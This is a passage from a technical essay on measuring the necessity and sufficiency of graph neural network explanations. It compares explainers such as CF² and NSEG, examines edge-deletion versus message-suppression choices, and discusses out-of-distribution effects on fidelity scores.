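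The alternative, x′, also differs. A child either had high exposure or did not, but a graph can lack its marked part in many ways. The researcher could delete one marked edge, delete them all or put something else in their place. Tan and colleagues use one alternative, the complement. This fits Pearl's framework, which excludes actions of the form "set X to this or that" because they complicate the probabilities. PN therefore depends on which alternative is chosen.

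Necessity can be scored differently for tabular data. In *A unified framework for evaluating robustness of Machine Learning Interpretability*, Chowdhury, Mustafa and colleagues (2025) study models that predict whether a drilling site holds oil or gas, partly from seismic features that experts grade from 1 to 5. To measure a feature's necessity, they change its value in many ways while holding the other features fixed, and count how often the prediction changes. If a grade of 5 were changed to 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and the prediction changed twice, that site would contribute 0.5 rather than 0 or 1. Averaging over sites also gives a score for a single feature, because a column means the same thing in every row.

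The graph version of PS departs further from Pearl's, which is the chance that a cause produces an effect in a setting that lacked both. Chowdhury and colleagues follow Pearl more closely. They take sites with the opposite prediction, insert the feature value under test and count how many switch to the target class. The equivalent for molecules would be to attach a nitro group to molecules predicted non-mutagenic and count how many are then predicted mutagenic. Tan and colleagues start from a molecule that already has the marked part and the predicted class, and delete everything except that part. Their PS is the share of marked parts that can support the prediction on their own.

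### The probability of passing both tests

Pearl also defines a joint quantity, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS):

$$PNS = P\left(Y_x = y,\ Y_{x'} = y'\right)$$

The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is not conditioned on exposure or outcome, so it covers the whole population. In the Utah data, the chance that a randomly chosen child would die with the exposure and survive without it is about 1.6 in 10,000. The probability of necessity (PN) is far higher because it covers only exposed children who died.

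*On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduces NSEG, an explainer built around the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Here x means that the network receives exactly the explanation subgraph, and x′ means that it receives anything else from the same graph. An explanation with a high PNS preserves the prediction on its own, while the alternatives change it.

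Cai and colleagues argue that PNS is non-identifiable because monotonicity may fail, so NSEG maximises a lower bound:

$$PNS \geq \max\{0,\ P(\text{flip without}) + P(\text{same with}) - 1\}$$

The bound follows from how much two events must overlap. If one has a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.8, they must occur together with a probability of at least 0.7. Tian and Pearl prove that experimental data alone cannot give a tighter bound without further assumptions.

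NSEG uses the network's class probabilities in place of the two terms. The bound then becomes the original class's probability given the explanation alone, minus its average probability over the alternatives. In one example from Cai and colleagues, the network gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.93 when it receives only the explanation. The probability falls to 0.41, 0.38 and 0.44 for the three alternatives they show, which change the edges, the features or both. The average is 0.41, so the bound estimated from these three alone would be 0.93 − 0.41 = 0.52.

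To explain a graph, NSEG starts from a random soft mask and repeatedly adjusts it to raise the bound, with penalties for large masks and for scores that aren't close to 0 or 1. At each step it samples alternatives by reversing the mask and adding random noise. If an edge has a score of 0.9, its reversed weight is 0.1, and noise of 0.2 would raise that to 0.3. The sampled graphs are therefore scattered around the complement. The formal definition is broader because it counts any other selection of edges as an alternative, even the intact graph, whose prediction cannot flip.

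Cai and colleagues criticise CF², the explainer from Tan and colleagues, for balancing necessity against sufficiency with a user-set weight and for checking necessity against only one counterfactual, the complement. The second criticism has some force, since the prediction on one altered graph may flip for reasons peculiar to that graph. But averaging over many alternatives makes the result depend on how often each is sampled, and Cai and colleagues choose uniform noise because they have no information favouring another distribution. With a single fixed removal, it is at least clear which alternative was used to judge necessity.

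Non-identifiability does not prevent researchers from scoring finished explanations by a fixed removal. In Utah, no child could be both exposed and unexposed, but a researcher can run the network on both the explanation subgraph and its complement and see whether both tests succeed. This requires neither monotonicity nor a bound. The same is true when the researcher samples many alternatives, provided that they use predicted classes and have decided how to sample. The class predicted from the explanation alone is fixed. If it matches the original prediction, PNS is the share of alternatives that flip the prediction, and otherwise it is zero. The lower bound gives the same value in both cases.

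Reading class probabilities as chances brings the problem back. Pearl shows that PN has no unique value in a model that specifies only a probability for each outcome. In the mutagenic example, if the chance of keeping the class is 0.93 and the chance of changing it is 0.59, the probability of both can be anything from 0.52 to 0.59. Evaluating an explanation doesn't require reading class probabilities this way, but it helps when searching for one, because class probabilities change gradually as the mask changes, while the predicted class changes in jumps that give the search no direction.

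### Results for NSEG

Cai and colleagues compared NSEG with CF² and other explainers on five datasets. Two of these are new here: Tree-Grid, an artificial dataset of grids attached to a tree, and MSRC_21, whose graphs represent images of 20 types of scene. They call their measures Fid+, Fid− and the charact score, which equal PN, one minus PS, and F_NS. The table converts their averages to PN and PS, for the version of NSEG that marks only edges and with all masks cut at 0.5:

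| Dataset | CF²: PN | CF²: PS | CF²: F_NS | NSEG: PN | NSEG: PS | NSEG: F_NS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BA-Shapes | 99.25% | 28.00% | 43.68% | 77.40% | 99.15% | 86.94% |
| Tree-Cycles | 28.67% | 85.72% | 42.96% | 24.83% | 94.17% | 39.30% |
| Tree-Grid | 55.17% | 43.67% | 48.75% | 99.14% | 100% | 99.57% |
| Mutagenicity | 96.56% | 99.20% | 97.86% | 97.92% | 99.20% | 98.56% |
| MSRC_21 | 97.04% | 48.00% | 64.23% | 96.00% | 66.88% | 78.84% |

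NSEG has a higher F_NS than CF² on four of the five datasets. The difference is large on BA-Shapes and Tree-Grid and almost zero on Mutagenicity. On MSRC_21, GNNExplainer scores higher than both, at 92.63%.

These results don't show that sampling many alternatives caused the improvement. Cai and colleagues tested versions of NSEG that optimize only necessity or only sufficiency, but none that uses a single alternative, and NSEG and CF² differ in other ways too. The PN in the table also comes from one complement per explanation, so it doesn't measure necessity against a range of alternatives. On BA-Shapes, NSEG's large lead comes entirely from sufficiency, since its PN is almost 22 points lower than that of CF².

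The cutoff had a large effect on PN on Tree-Cycles. Cai and colleagues attribute NSEG's low PN there to the conversion from soft to hard masks. The version of NSEG that marks both features and edges had a PN of 100% with soft masks and 21.61% after conversion to hard masks. CF² reached only 28.67%, although Tan and colleagues had reported 100% for it on the same dataset. The two teams trained separate networks, with test accuracies of about 90% and 98%, so the same explainer's PN on the same dataset can differ between studies.

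### Why F_NS overstates the joint result

In the earlier five-graph example, F_NS was 0.6 although only one explanation in five passed both tests. Published averages can reveal the same kind of gap. For CF² on BA-Shapes, Tan and colleagues report a PN of 76.73% and a PS of 68.22%. The share of explanations that pass both tests cannot exceed 68.22%, since that is all that pass the sufficiency test. For the lower limit, the bound that NSEG maximises applies to shares as well as to probabilities:

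$$76.73\% + 68.22\% - 100\% = 44.95\%$$

The true share is therefore between 44.95% and 68.22%. It equals the lower figure if every explanation passes at least one test, which is Cai and colleagues' version of monotonicity applied to the whole set. It equals the higher figure if every sufficient explanation is also necessary. F_NS is about 72%, which is above this range.

The same thing happens with any unequal pair of scores. Suppose PS is the lower of the two and is above zero. Then PN + PS is at most 2PN, so:

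$$F_{NS} = PS \cdot \frac{2PN}{PN + PS} \geq PS$$

If PN is lower, the same argument applies with the scores swapped. The harmonic mean is therefore at least as high as the lower score, which is at least as high as the joint share. The harmonic mean and the joint share can be equal only when PN equals PS and exactly the same explanations pass both tests.

Two explainers with the same PN, PS and F_NS can have very different joint shares. Suppose one passes both tests on half of the graphs and fails both on the rest, while another passes only the necessity test on half of the graphs and only the sufficiency test on the other half. Both have a PN, a PS and an F_NS of 50%, but the joint share is 50% for the first and zero for the second.

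This uncertainty affects a published comparison on Tree-Cycles. Based on the averages Cai and colleagues report, the share of explanations that pass both tests is between 14.39% and 28.67% for CF² and between 19.00% and 24.83% for NSEG. Either explainer could therefore have the larger share, even though CF² has the higher F_NS.

Tan and colleagues modelled F_NS on the F₁ score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of marked edges that are correct, and recall is the share of correct edges that the explainer marked. Because these are shares of different sets, there is no group of cases in which to count joint successes. PN and PS are shares of the same explained graphs, so a researcher can count the joint successes directly:

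$$\text{joint share} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_k \mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}'_k \neq \hat{y}_k\right]\cdot\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}''_k = \hat{y}_k\right]$$

Here ŷ′ is again the class predicted from the complement, and ŷ″ is the class predicted from the explanation alone. Calculating PN and PS already gives both classes for every graph, so reporting the joint share requires no further runs of the network.

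## What it means to remove edges and features from a graph network

To calculate PN, a researcher runs the network on the complement, but there are several ways to remove the explanation subgraph. Deleting an edge, for instance, also changes how many neighbours its two nodes have, and many networks use that number when they combine messages. Keeping the edge but blocking its message leaves that number unchanged. The two operations can produce different predicted classes, so whether an explanation counts as necessary can depend on which one is used.

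### Five ways to remove two oxygens

The nitrogen atom in a nitro group has three neighbours, one ring carbon and two oxygens. Suppose that a network averages the messages an atom receives, and that each message is simply the sender's features, with slots for carbon, nitrogen and oxygen. In the intact molecule, the nitrogen receives (1/3, 0, 2/3) in the first round. The table shows what it receives after five operations that could all pass for removing the oxygens:

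| Operation | What the nitrogen receives | Other effects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete both nitrogen–oxygen bonds | (1, 0, 0) | The oxygens stay in the molecule as isolated atoms |
| Silence the messages on both bonds | (1/3, 0, 0) | The nitrogen still counts as having three neighbours |
| Set the oxygens' features to zero | (1/3, 0, 0) | In later rounds, the oxygens send back what they received from the nitrogen |
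| Delete both oxygen atoms | (1, 0, 0) | The oxygens no longer contribute to the prediction for the whole molecule |
| Scale both bonds by soft scores | (1/3, 0, 1/6) | Part of each message remains |

The last row is for a hypothetical explainer that scored the two bonds 0.8 and 0.7 and all others 0, so 20% of the first oxygen message and 30% of the second remain.

The first two operations both leave only the carbon's message. Deletion raises its weight from 1/3 to 1, because the average now covers a single neighbour. After silencing, its weight is still 1/3, because the average covers all three neighbours, two of which contribute zeros.

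The effect on PN depends on how the network uses these numbers. Suppose it predicts "mutagenic" when the three slots add up to more than 0.5. They add up to 1 both before and after deletion, so the prediction stays the same. Silencing reduces the sum to 1/3, which flips the prediction. Now suppose the network instead predicts "mutagenic" when the carbon slot is below 0.5. Silencing leaves that slot at 1/3, so the prediction stays the same, but deletion raises it to 1 and flips the prediction. If every molecule in a dataset behaved like this one, PN would be 0% under deletion and 100% under silencing with the first rule, and the reverse with the second.

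Both results are correct. Under the carbon rule, the oxygens matter only because they dilute the carbon's share of the average, and deletion ends that dilution while silencing preserves it. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni call the two operations structural deletion and message suppression and argue that neither is preferable in general. Structural deletion tests whether the prediction would change if the bond were absent, while message suppression tests whether it would change if the bond were present but carried no message. Tan and colleagues give the network a new adjacency matrix, so their formula, read literally, describes structural deletion.

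### Zeroed features and deleted nodes

The formula for PN removes a feature by setting it to zero, but the meaning of zero depends on the data. If a feature records whether a paper contains a certain word, zero describes an ordinary paper without that word. If an atom's features have one slot for each element, an atom with zero in every slot doesn't correspond to any element. For a measured quantity such as electric charge, zero is a possible value, so setting the feature to zero replaces one piece of evidence with another instead of removing it.

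Zeroing a node's features doesn't disconnect it either. In the network from the first section, which adds messages instead of averaging them, the zeroed nitrogen still collects (1, 0, 2) from its neighbours in the first round and passes it to the ring carbon in the second. The carbon therefore still receives information about the oxygens through an atom the researcher meant to remove, whereas deleting the nitrogen would cut that route.

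In many artificial datasets, every node has the same constant feature. This feature alone can't distinguish classes, but if the constant is 1, a network that adds messages can use it to count neighbours. Setting it to zero at one node removes that node from its neighbours' counts, even though the edges remain.

Deleting nodes also affects the step that combines all nodes into one prediction. Tan and colleagues' networks average the lists of all the atoms in a molecule. If a researcher deletes only the nitrogen–oxygen bonds, the oxygens remain in that average with their own features. A network that only detected oxygen atoms would make the same prediction without the bonds, but deleting the atoms could flip it. In a 30-atom molecule, deleting both oxygens would also raise every other atom's weight in the average from 1/30 to 1/28.

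Azzolin and colleagues note that in node classification, evaluators never delete the node whose prediction they are explaining, since there would be no prediction left to compare. If an explanation marks all of a paper's citations but none of its features, the complement still contains the paper and its words. When those words are enough to identify the paper's field, deleting every citation won't flip the prediction.

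### When deletion and silencing agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that structural deletion and message suppression give identical outputs if every layer of the network meets two conditions and the final prediction depends only on the nodes' final lists. First, adding zeros to the incoming messages must never change the pooled message. A sum meets this condition, but an average doesn't, because the zeros count in its denominator. Second, the weight of each remaining message must not depend on which other edges exist.

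The proof goes round by round. Both operations start from the same features, so the surviving edges carry the same messages with the same weights. Deletion leaves out the other messages and suppression replaces them with zeros, so the pooled message is the same either way. Every node therefore has the same list under both operations after the first round, and the same argument applies to each later round.

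The graph isomorphism network (GIN) adds up its messages and gives each a weight of 1, so it meets both conditions. The graph convolutional network (GCN), the type that Tan and colleagues explained, also adds messages but fails the condition on weights. It multiplies the message from u to v by

$$c_{uv} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u\,\tilde{d}_v}}$$

where d̃ is a node's number of neighbours plus one. In the nitro group, the ring carbon and the nitrogen have three neighbours each, so the carbon's message to the nitrogen has a weight of 1/√(4 · 4) = 0.25. Deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds lowers the nitrogen's d̃ to 2 and raises the weight to 1/√(4 · 2) ≈ 0.35. Suppression leaves it at 0.25.

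GATv2 fails the same condition for a different reason. Its attention mechanism computes a score for each neighbour and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If the weights were 0.2 for the carbon and 0.4 for each oxygen, deleting the oxygen bonds would raise the carbon's weight to 1, while suppression would leave it at 0.2.

For networks that add weighted messages, Di Mauro and colleagues derive the difference between the two operations at node v after the first round of pooling:

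$$\Delta_v = \sum_{u\ \text{surviving}} \left[c_{uv}^{\text{after}} - c_{uv}^{\text{before}}\right]\psi_{uv}$$

Here ψ is the unweighted message, and the two weights are those after and before the deletion. The removed edges contribute nothing under either operation, so the difference comes entirely from edges outside the explanation. In the earlier example, averaging over three neighbours gives each message a weight of 1/3, and the deletion raises the remaining message's weight to 1, so the difference is (1 − 1/3) · (1, 0, 0) = (2/3, 0, 0). Large changes in weight don't always produce a large difference, because their effects can cancel. For example, if two messages are 1 and −1 and both their weights rise by 2, the pooled message stays the same.

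To check the theory, Di Mauro and colleagues tested untrained networks by removing every possible set of edges from a small graph. The largest difference in a class score was 0 for GIN, 0.605 for GCN and 0.715 for GATv2. For GraphSAGE, which can either add or average messages, it was 0 with addition and 0.410 with averaging. Since the networks had random weights, these figures only confirm that the outputs can differ.

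### How much the choice matters in trained networks

Many explainers remove or weaken edges while they search for an explanation, so the choice of operation can affect both the explanation and its evaluation. Di Mauro and colleagues therefore tested whether an explainer does better when the evaluator uses the same operation as the explainer.

They ranked edges by integrated gradients, a method that gradually raises the strength of all edges from 0 to 1 and credits each edge with a share of the resulting change in output. They built one ranking by changing the edges before the network computed its weights, which corresponds to structural deletion. They built the other by scaling the messages after the network had computed its weights, which corresponds to message suppression. They then evaluated each ranking under both operations by removing the top 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of edges, recording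 how far the score of the originally predicted class fell, and taking the area under the resulting curve.

The experiment covered nine graph-classification datasets. For each combination of dataset and network type, Di Mauro and colleagues trained 40 networks, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and explained up to 50 test graphs for each. They excluded one dataset, Tox21, from the main comparison because its networks had learned too little. That left 11 combinations, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. Another nine combinations, with GIN, served as controls. The two operations should give identical class scores on the controls, and the largest gap was below 0.00001, which is consistent with rounding error.

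The table shows five of the 11 combinations. Each advantage is the area for the ranking built with the evaluator's operation minus the area for the other ranking:

| Dataset and network | Advantage of the structural ranking under deletion | Advantage of the message ranking under suppression | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
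| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

The sum, called the interaction, measures how much the comparison between the rankings depends on the evaluator's operation. It was reliably positive in 10 of the 11 combinations. In nine of these, each ranking beat the other under its own operation. In the tenth, Synth-Dist, the message ranking was better under both operations. BA-2Motifs had no clear interaction (95% confidence interval −0.561 to 0.064), and its estimate varied with depth, from 0.43 for two layers to −0.92 for four.

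These experiments removed each direction of an edge separately, so a bond could lose the message from nitrogen to oxygen but keep the one from oxygen to nitrogen. When Di Mauro and colleagues removed both directions together, as in the earlier matrix example, each ranking performed best under its own operation in all 11 combinations.

For these results, Di Mauro and colleagues measured how far the original class's score fell, not how often the prediction flipped. They calculated flip rates only for their comparison of GNNExplainer with SubgraphX, which used structural deletion alone. Their result for GIN still applies exactly to PN, because identical outputs give identical predicted classes. For GCN and GATv2, the outputs differ, but a prediction flips only if another class overtakes the original one, so PN could differ greatly between the operations or not at all. The areas also combine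 five removal sizes, whereas PN is calculated from one explanation subgraph per graph.

Another of their experiments, which kept GNNExplainer's rankings fixed and changed only the evaluator's operation, gives a rough idea of how PN might change. For the GCN on Mutagenicity, the area based on the predicted class's probability was 0.057 larger under suppression. The curve runs from 0 to 50% of edges, so dividing by 0.5 gives an average difference in probability of about 11 percentage points. That difference could flip many predictions near the boundary between classes but few confident ones.

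The direction of the difference between deletion and suppression varied, so no simple correction could convert the results of one into those of the other. For the GCN on Reddit-Binary, a dataset of online discussions, deletion had the larger effect. On BA-2Motifs, suppression lowered the class score more than deletion did but lowered the probability less. The 95% interval for the difference in probability excluded zero in nine of the 11 combinations.

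Whether evaluations favour explainers built with the same removal operation is less clear for GNNExplainer, which appears in many PN comparisons. Di Mauro and colleagues built a version of GNNExplainer with each operation, and each version beat the other under its own operation in only four of 11 combinations. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave quite different rankings, and they treat this part of the work as exploratory. They recommend that evaluators state which operation they used and test both when the research question gives no reason to prefer one. Testing both for PN would require one more run of the network per graph.

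### Soft scores and software defaults

In practice, the software often determines how edges and features are removed. In PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, fidelity+ is the flip rate for explanations of a model's predictions, so it has the same form as PN. To obtain the complement, the function subtracts every mask value from 1 and passes the results to the network. In the copy of the library that Debian distributes, the network then receives the node features multiplied by their mask. An edge mask works similarly. The function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.models.explainer* attaches it to every message-passing layer and leaves the list of edges unchanged.

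The library's GNNExplainer mask, as Di Mauro and colleagues describe it, multiplies messages after the network has computed their weights, so a hard mask suppresses messages. Explaining a GCN with this mask may therefore give a different PN from deleting the edges, which is the operation Tan and colleagues' formula implies.

With a soft mask, the function doesn't remove the explanation completely. In the first section's example, the explainer scored the bond between ring and nitrogen 0.9 and the nitrogen–oxygen bonds 0.8 and 0.7. If the network adds messages, the nitrogen receives (1, 0, 2) in the intact molecule. A cutoff of 0.5 marks all three bonds, and removing them leaves (0, 0, 0). Weighting each bond by 1 minus its soft score leaves (0.1, 0, 0.5). If the network predicts "mutagenic" whenever the oxygen slot exceeds 0.25, only removal with the cutoff flips the prediction. Soft scores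 also weaken edges outside the explanation. The ring bond scored 0.4 falls below the cutoff and so belongs to the complement, but it would lose 40% of its strength.

The library also has a function, in Debian's *explanation.py*, that returns the graph without any node or edge whose score is above zero. If a soft mask gives every edge a positive score, however small, the function removes them all. Users of either function therefore need to apply a cutoff first to get PN as Tan and colleagues define it.

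Users of the Deep Graph Library (DGL), another software package for GNNs, have run into the same ambiguity. The example network in DGL's *Torch Module for GNNExplainer* multiplies each message by its edge's weight and adds the results, so a weight of zero has the same effect as deleting the edge. In a forum thread, *Question about GNNExplainer*, a user asked whether edges with zero weight would still count in the denominator of an average. Someone replied that they would, but that the zeros make no difference. That is true of a sum but not of an average, as the nitrogen example shows.

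Soft scores also explain why Tan and colleagues' formula for PN doesn't match Azzolin and colleagues' description of it as multiplying by importance scores. CF² uses soft masks only while searching for an explanation, and Tan and colleagues then apply a threshold of 0.5. This is consistent with the instructions in *Code for paper "Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations"*, which have users replace DGL's file for graph convolutions "for the relaxation purpose". Tan and colleagues call the use of soft masks in the search "relaxation".

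Azzolin and colleagues add in their appendix that PN behaves exactly like Fidelity+ when every score is zero or one (a hard mask). Since Fidelity+ deletes the marked edges, the two descriptions agree for hard masks, provided that "multiplying by the scores" means multiplying by one minus the score. With soft scores, PN is a different measure. Using a hard mask doesn't determine whether a GCN recomputes its weights after the removal. The instructions for the CF² code don't specify whether the replacement file does this, although it could affect the PN values of the three-layer GCNs in the original study.

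### Removing only part of an explanation

Evaluators can also alter an explanation subgraph without removing all of it. Azzolin and colleagues use this freedom to prove that the choice of permitted alterations can move a score across its whole range. Suppose that deleting a whole nitro group flips a prediction but deleting one nitrogen–oxygen bond doesn't. The explanation's necessity is then 1 if the evaluator permits only the first deletion and 0 if the evaluator permits only the second.

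The proof requires only one altered graph that flips the prediction and one that doesn't, a condition that Azzolin and colleagues consider common in practice. For necessity, a graph that doesn't flip the prediction always exists, because their definition allows any altered graph that contains the whole complement, including the intact graph. The proof is therefore a good reason to report which alterations are permitted.

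The sufficiency experiments by Azzolin and colleagues give some evidence of how often sensible choices of alterations lead to different rankings. The earlier result, in which GSAT and LECI swapped places, came from an artificial dataset called Motif2. They also compared a set of alterations that included swapping in another graph's complement with a set that didn't on two more datasets, Motif-Size and CMNIST, and on test graphs that differed from the training data, with CIGA as the third network.

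The ranking of the three networks changed in two of the six comparisons, both on Motif2. One was on the unfamiliar test graphs, where CIGA led LECI by 85 to 83 when swaps were allowed and trailed it by 86 to 88 when they weren't. Those gaps are small compared with the variation between training runs. Scores sometimes moved much further. On unfamiliar Motif-Size graphs, CIGA scored 55 with swaps and 70 without, but stayed third. Azzolin and colleagues didn't run the equivalent comparison for necessity, so these results don't show how often changing the permitted alterations would reorder explainers ranked by PN.

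## Predictions on graphs unlike the training data

Deleting part of a graph can make it out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the graphs in the training data. If the prediction then flips, the deletion may have removed the evidence for the original class, or the network may have responded erratically to an unfamiliar input. PN counts both cases as signs that the explanation was necessary.

### A molecule that cannot exist

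In the earlier matrix example, deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds of a nitro group left the nitrogen with one bond and the oxygens with none. Neutral nitrogen normally forms three bonds and oxygen two, so no stable compound has this structure, and a dataset of real compounds won't contain it. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* that removing atoms or bonds often breaks these valency rules.

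Training does little to determine how a network classifies a graph unlike its training data. An accurate network's class probabilities are about right for typical graphs, but *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2023) points out that neither the explanation subgraph nor its complement is typical.

A made-up network shows how this can produce a misleading flip. It adds 1 to a score if the molecule contains chlorine, subtracts 0.8 for every unbonded oxygen atom, and predicts "mutagenic" if the total is above zero. No training molecule contains an unbonded oxygen, so the second term is always zero and training never corrects its weight. A molecule with chlorine and a nitro group scores 1, entirely because of the chlorine. Deleting the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds leaves two unbonded oxygens, which lowers the score to 1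 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6 and flips the prediction. PN would count the nitro group as necessary, although the network has no rule about nitro groups.

Unfamiliar graphs can also hide a prediction's real dependence on the marked subgraph. Wu and colleagues trained a network on TR3, a set of 3,000 artificial graphs that each contain a house, a cycle or a "crane" attached to a tree. When they gave it isolated subgraphs, it classified many different ones as cycles. If it did the same with complements, the graphs left after removing the marked subgraph, its prediction would change for almost every graph with a house and almost no graph with a cycle, whatever the explainer had marked.

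How serious the problem is depends on the data and on which part of the graph the researcher deletes. Deleting a few edges from CiteSeer probably leaves a familiar graph, because a scientific paper with one fewer citation is still an ordinary paper. Zheng and colleagues count only two edges in the nitro group, so a molecule without them is still mostly intact, but those two edges alone look nothing like a molecule. For a network trained on whole molecules, the sufficiency test, which keeps only the explanation, is therefore likely to produce a less familiar input than the necessity test, which deletes the explanation.

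The removal test is the more doubtful one for self-explainable GNNs, which learn to predict from the subgraphs they select. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn that the graph encoder never trains on the complements of those subgraphs.

### How much unfamiliar graphs matter in practice

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) tested whether deletions lower accuracy even when they remove nothing relevant to the label. One of their datasets, BA-HouseGrid, consists of artificial graphs with either houses or grids attached. They deleted the edges outside the houses and grids first, which should have left the classes easy to tell apart, but the network's accuracy fell. The same happened on the MUTAG molecules. When they trained the network further on the reduced graphs, its accuracy no longer fell, so the remaining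 edges still contained enough information for classification.

This suggests that unfamiliarity caused much of the original drop. It isn't conclusive, because the original network might have relied on some of the supposedly irrelevant edges and then learned to do without them during further training. The experiment also deleted up to 90% of the edges, far more than most explanations mark.

Wu and colleagues found large effects when they kept only the explanation. In one TR3 graph that their network had classified as a house, the network gave the house alone a probability of 0.21 for that class, but gave 0.70 to a subgraph with less of the relevant structure. Across the dataset, the average score fell from 0.958 for whole graphs to 0.438 for the correct explanations alone. These figures bear directly on PS, and they make it plausible that unfamiliar complements also distort PN, but they don't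 show how many flips those complements cause.

### Whether a flip on a strange graph counts

A defender of PN can reply that such a flip still shows how the network behaves. The formula doesn't refer to the training data, and the network assigns a class to every graph, chemically possible or not. In the made-up example, the penalty for unbonded oxygens is as much a part of the network as the rule about chlorine. Sometimes a researcher needs to know about such flips whatever their cause, for example when a citation database has gaps and the missing edges could change predictions.

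But a user who asks for an explanation usually wants to know why the network classified the intact molecule as it did. The penalty that causes the flip contributed nothing to that prediction, because the intact molecule has no unbonded oxygens.

A control deletion can help separate the two cases. If the same molecule has other oxygens outside the nitro group, the researcher can disconnect two of those instead. The made-up network would flip again, which suggests that losing the nitro group in particular didn't cause the first flip. For a real network the result would be harder to interpret, because the other bonds might also be evidence for the class.

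For explaining individual predictions, the user's side of this argument is stronger. A remedy should therefore reduce the mismatch between the altered graph and the training data while still testing the network that made the prediction. Several of the proposed remedies reduce the mismatch but, in doing so, stop testing that network.

### Deleting a random part of the explanation

Zheng and colleagues leave the network unchanged and delete less. Their robust version of Fidelity+ is:

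$$Fid_{\alpha_1,+} = \mathbb{E}\left[P(Y \mid G) - P\left(Y \mid G - E_{\alpha_1}(R)\right)\right]$$

Here G is the graph, Y its label and R the explanation subgraph. E with the subscript α₁ is the random set of edges to delete, which includes each edge of R with probability α₁. Setting α₁ to 1 deletes the whole explanation and gives ordinary Fidelity+, while setting it to 0 deletes nothing, so the score is always zero. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1, which deletes a tenth of the explanation's edges on average, and take 50 samples. Scoring an explanation therefore takes about 50 runs of the network on altered graphs instead of one, but no further training.

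When an explanation is as small as the two nitrogen–oxygen bonds, most samples remove neither bond. The chance of keeping both is 0.9² = 81%, the chance of losing exactly one is 18%, and the chance of losing both is 1%. If a prediction flips only when both bonds are missing, it flips in about 1% of these samples, even though deleting the whole explanation flips it every time. Robust fidelity can help compare explanations, but its value doesn't show how often predictions depend on them.

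Deleting fewer edges doesn't guarantee a realistic graph either. Zheng and colleagues support their approach with a proof that assumes a network becomes less reliable as a graph differs from typical graphs by more edges. Losing one bond is a minor change by that measure, but deleting a single nitrogen–oxygen bond is enough to leave an oxygen atom with no bonds and trigger the made-up network's penalty.

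To test the score, Zheng and colleagues built explanations of known quality. They started from the correct subgraph, removed between 0 and 90% of its edges and added between 0 and 90% of the other edges. As a gold standard they used edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn each explanation back into the correct one. A good score should fall as this distance grows, which would give a rank correlation of −1:

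| Dataset | GCN, Fidelity+ | GCN, robust | GIN, Fidelity+ | GIN, robust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The robust score agrees almost perfectly with the gold standard in seven of the eight cases, while ordinary Fidelity+ often fails. These correlations are a less demanding test than they look, because Zheng and colleagues calculated them separately for each share of added edges. Each one therefore compares only six levels of missing edges, with scores averaged over ten random explanations per level. The test also can't show whether the score penalises irrelevant edges, because the share of added edges is constant within each comparison.

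Some of the gain in the table may also come from robust fidelity separating explanations that Fidelity+ scores the same, rather than from more familiar graphs. Suppose a network detects six-edge rings perfectly, even in graphs unlike its training data. Deleting any three edges breaks the ring, as does deleting all six, so Fidelity+ gives the same score to an explanation that marks half the ring and one that marks all of it. Under robust fidelity, the chance of breaking the ring is 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% for the half and 1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47% for the whole. The robust score would rank the two correctly, although this network has no trouble with unfamiliar graphs.

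The one failure is GIN on Tree-Grid, where both scores rank the explanations exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN, which was designed for graph classification, generalises poorly on this node-classification task. If so, the network may not rely on the grids at all, and the gold standard would then be the wrong reference for judging whether an explanation is faithful.

### Training the network on reduced graphs

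GInX-Eval instead trains the network on graphs with edges deleted. Amara and colleagues rank each graph's edges with an explainer and delete the top 10% from every training and test graph. They then fine-tune the network (continue its training) on the reduced training graphs and measure its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. They repeat this for 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%. The GInX score at each level is one minus the accuracy, so a high score means the deleted edges contained information the network could not recover from the rest of the graph.

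This procedure takes a lot of computation. Each explainer must explain the training graphs as well as the test graphs, and each needs a separate round of fine-tuning at every level. With nine levels, the 12 explainers that Amara and colleagues compare need 108 rounds for a single network and dataset. The researchers present the procedure as a way to check other measures and don't recommend it for routine use.

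The results differ sharply from those of ordinary removal tests. Saliency, Integrated Gradients and other gradient-based explainers scored better than GNNExplainer on a faithfulness measure without fine-tuning, but worse on most datasets with fine-tuning. On every dataset with known correct explanations except Benzene, a set of molecules, random deletions lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the correct explanations did. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations among edges. On MUTAG, deleting 90% of edges, starting with the correct explanation, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning. They report the drop with fine-tuning as 0.18 in one passage and 28% in another, so its size is uncertain.

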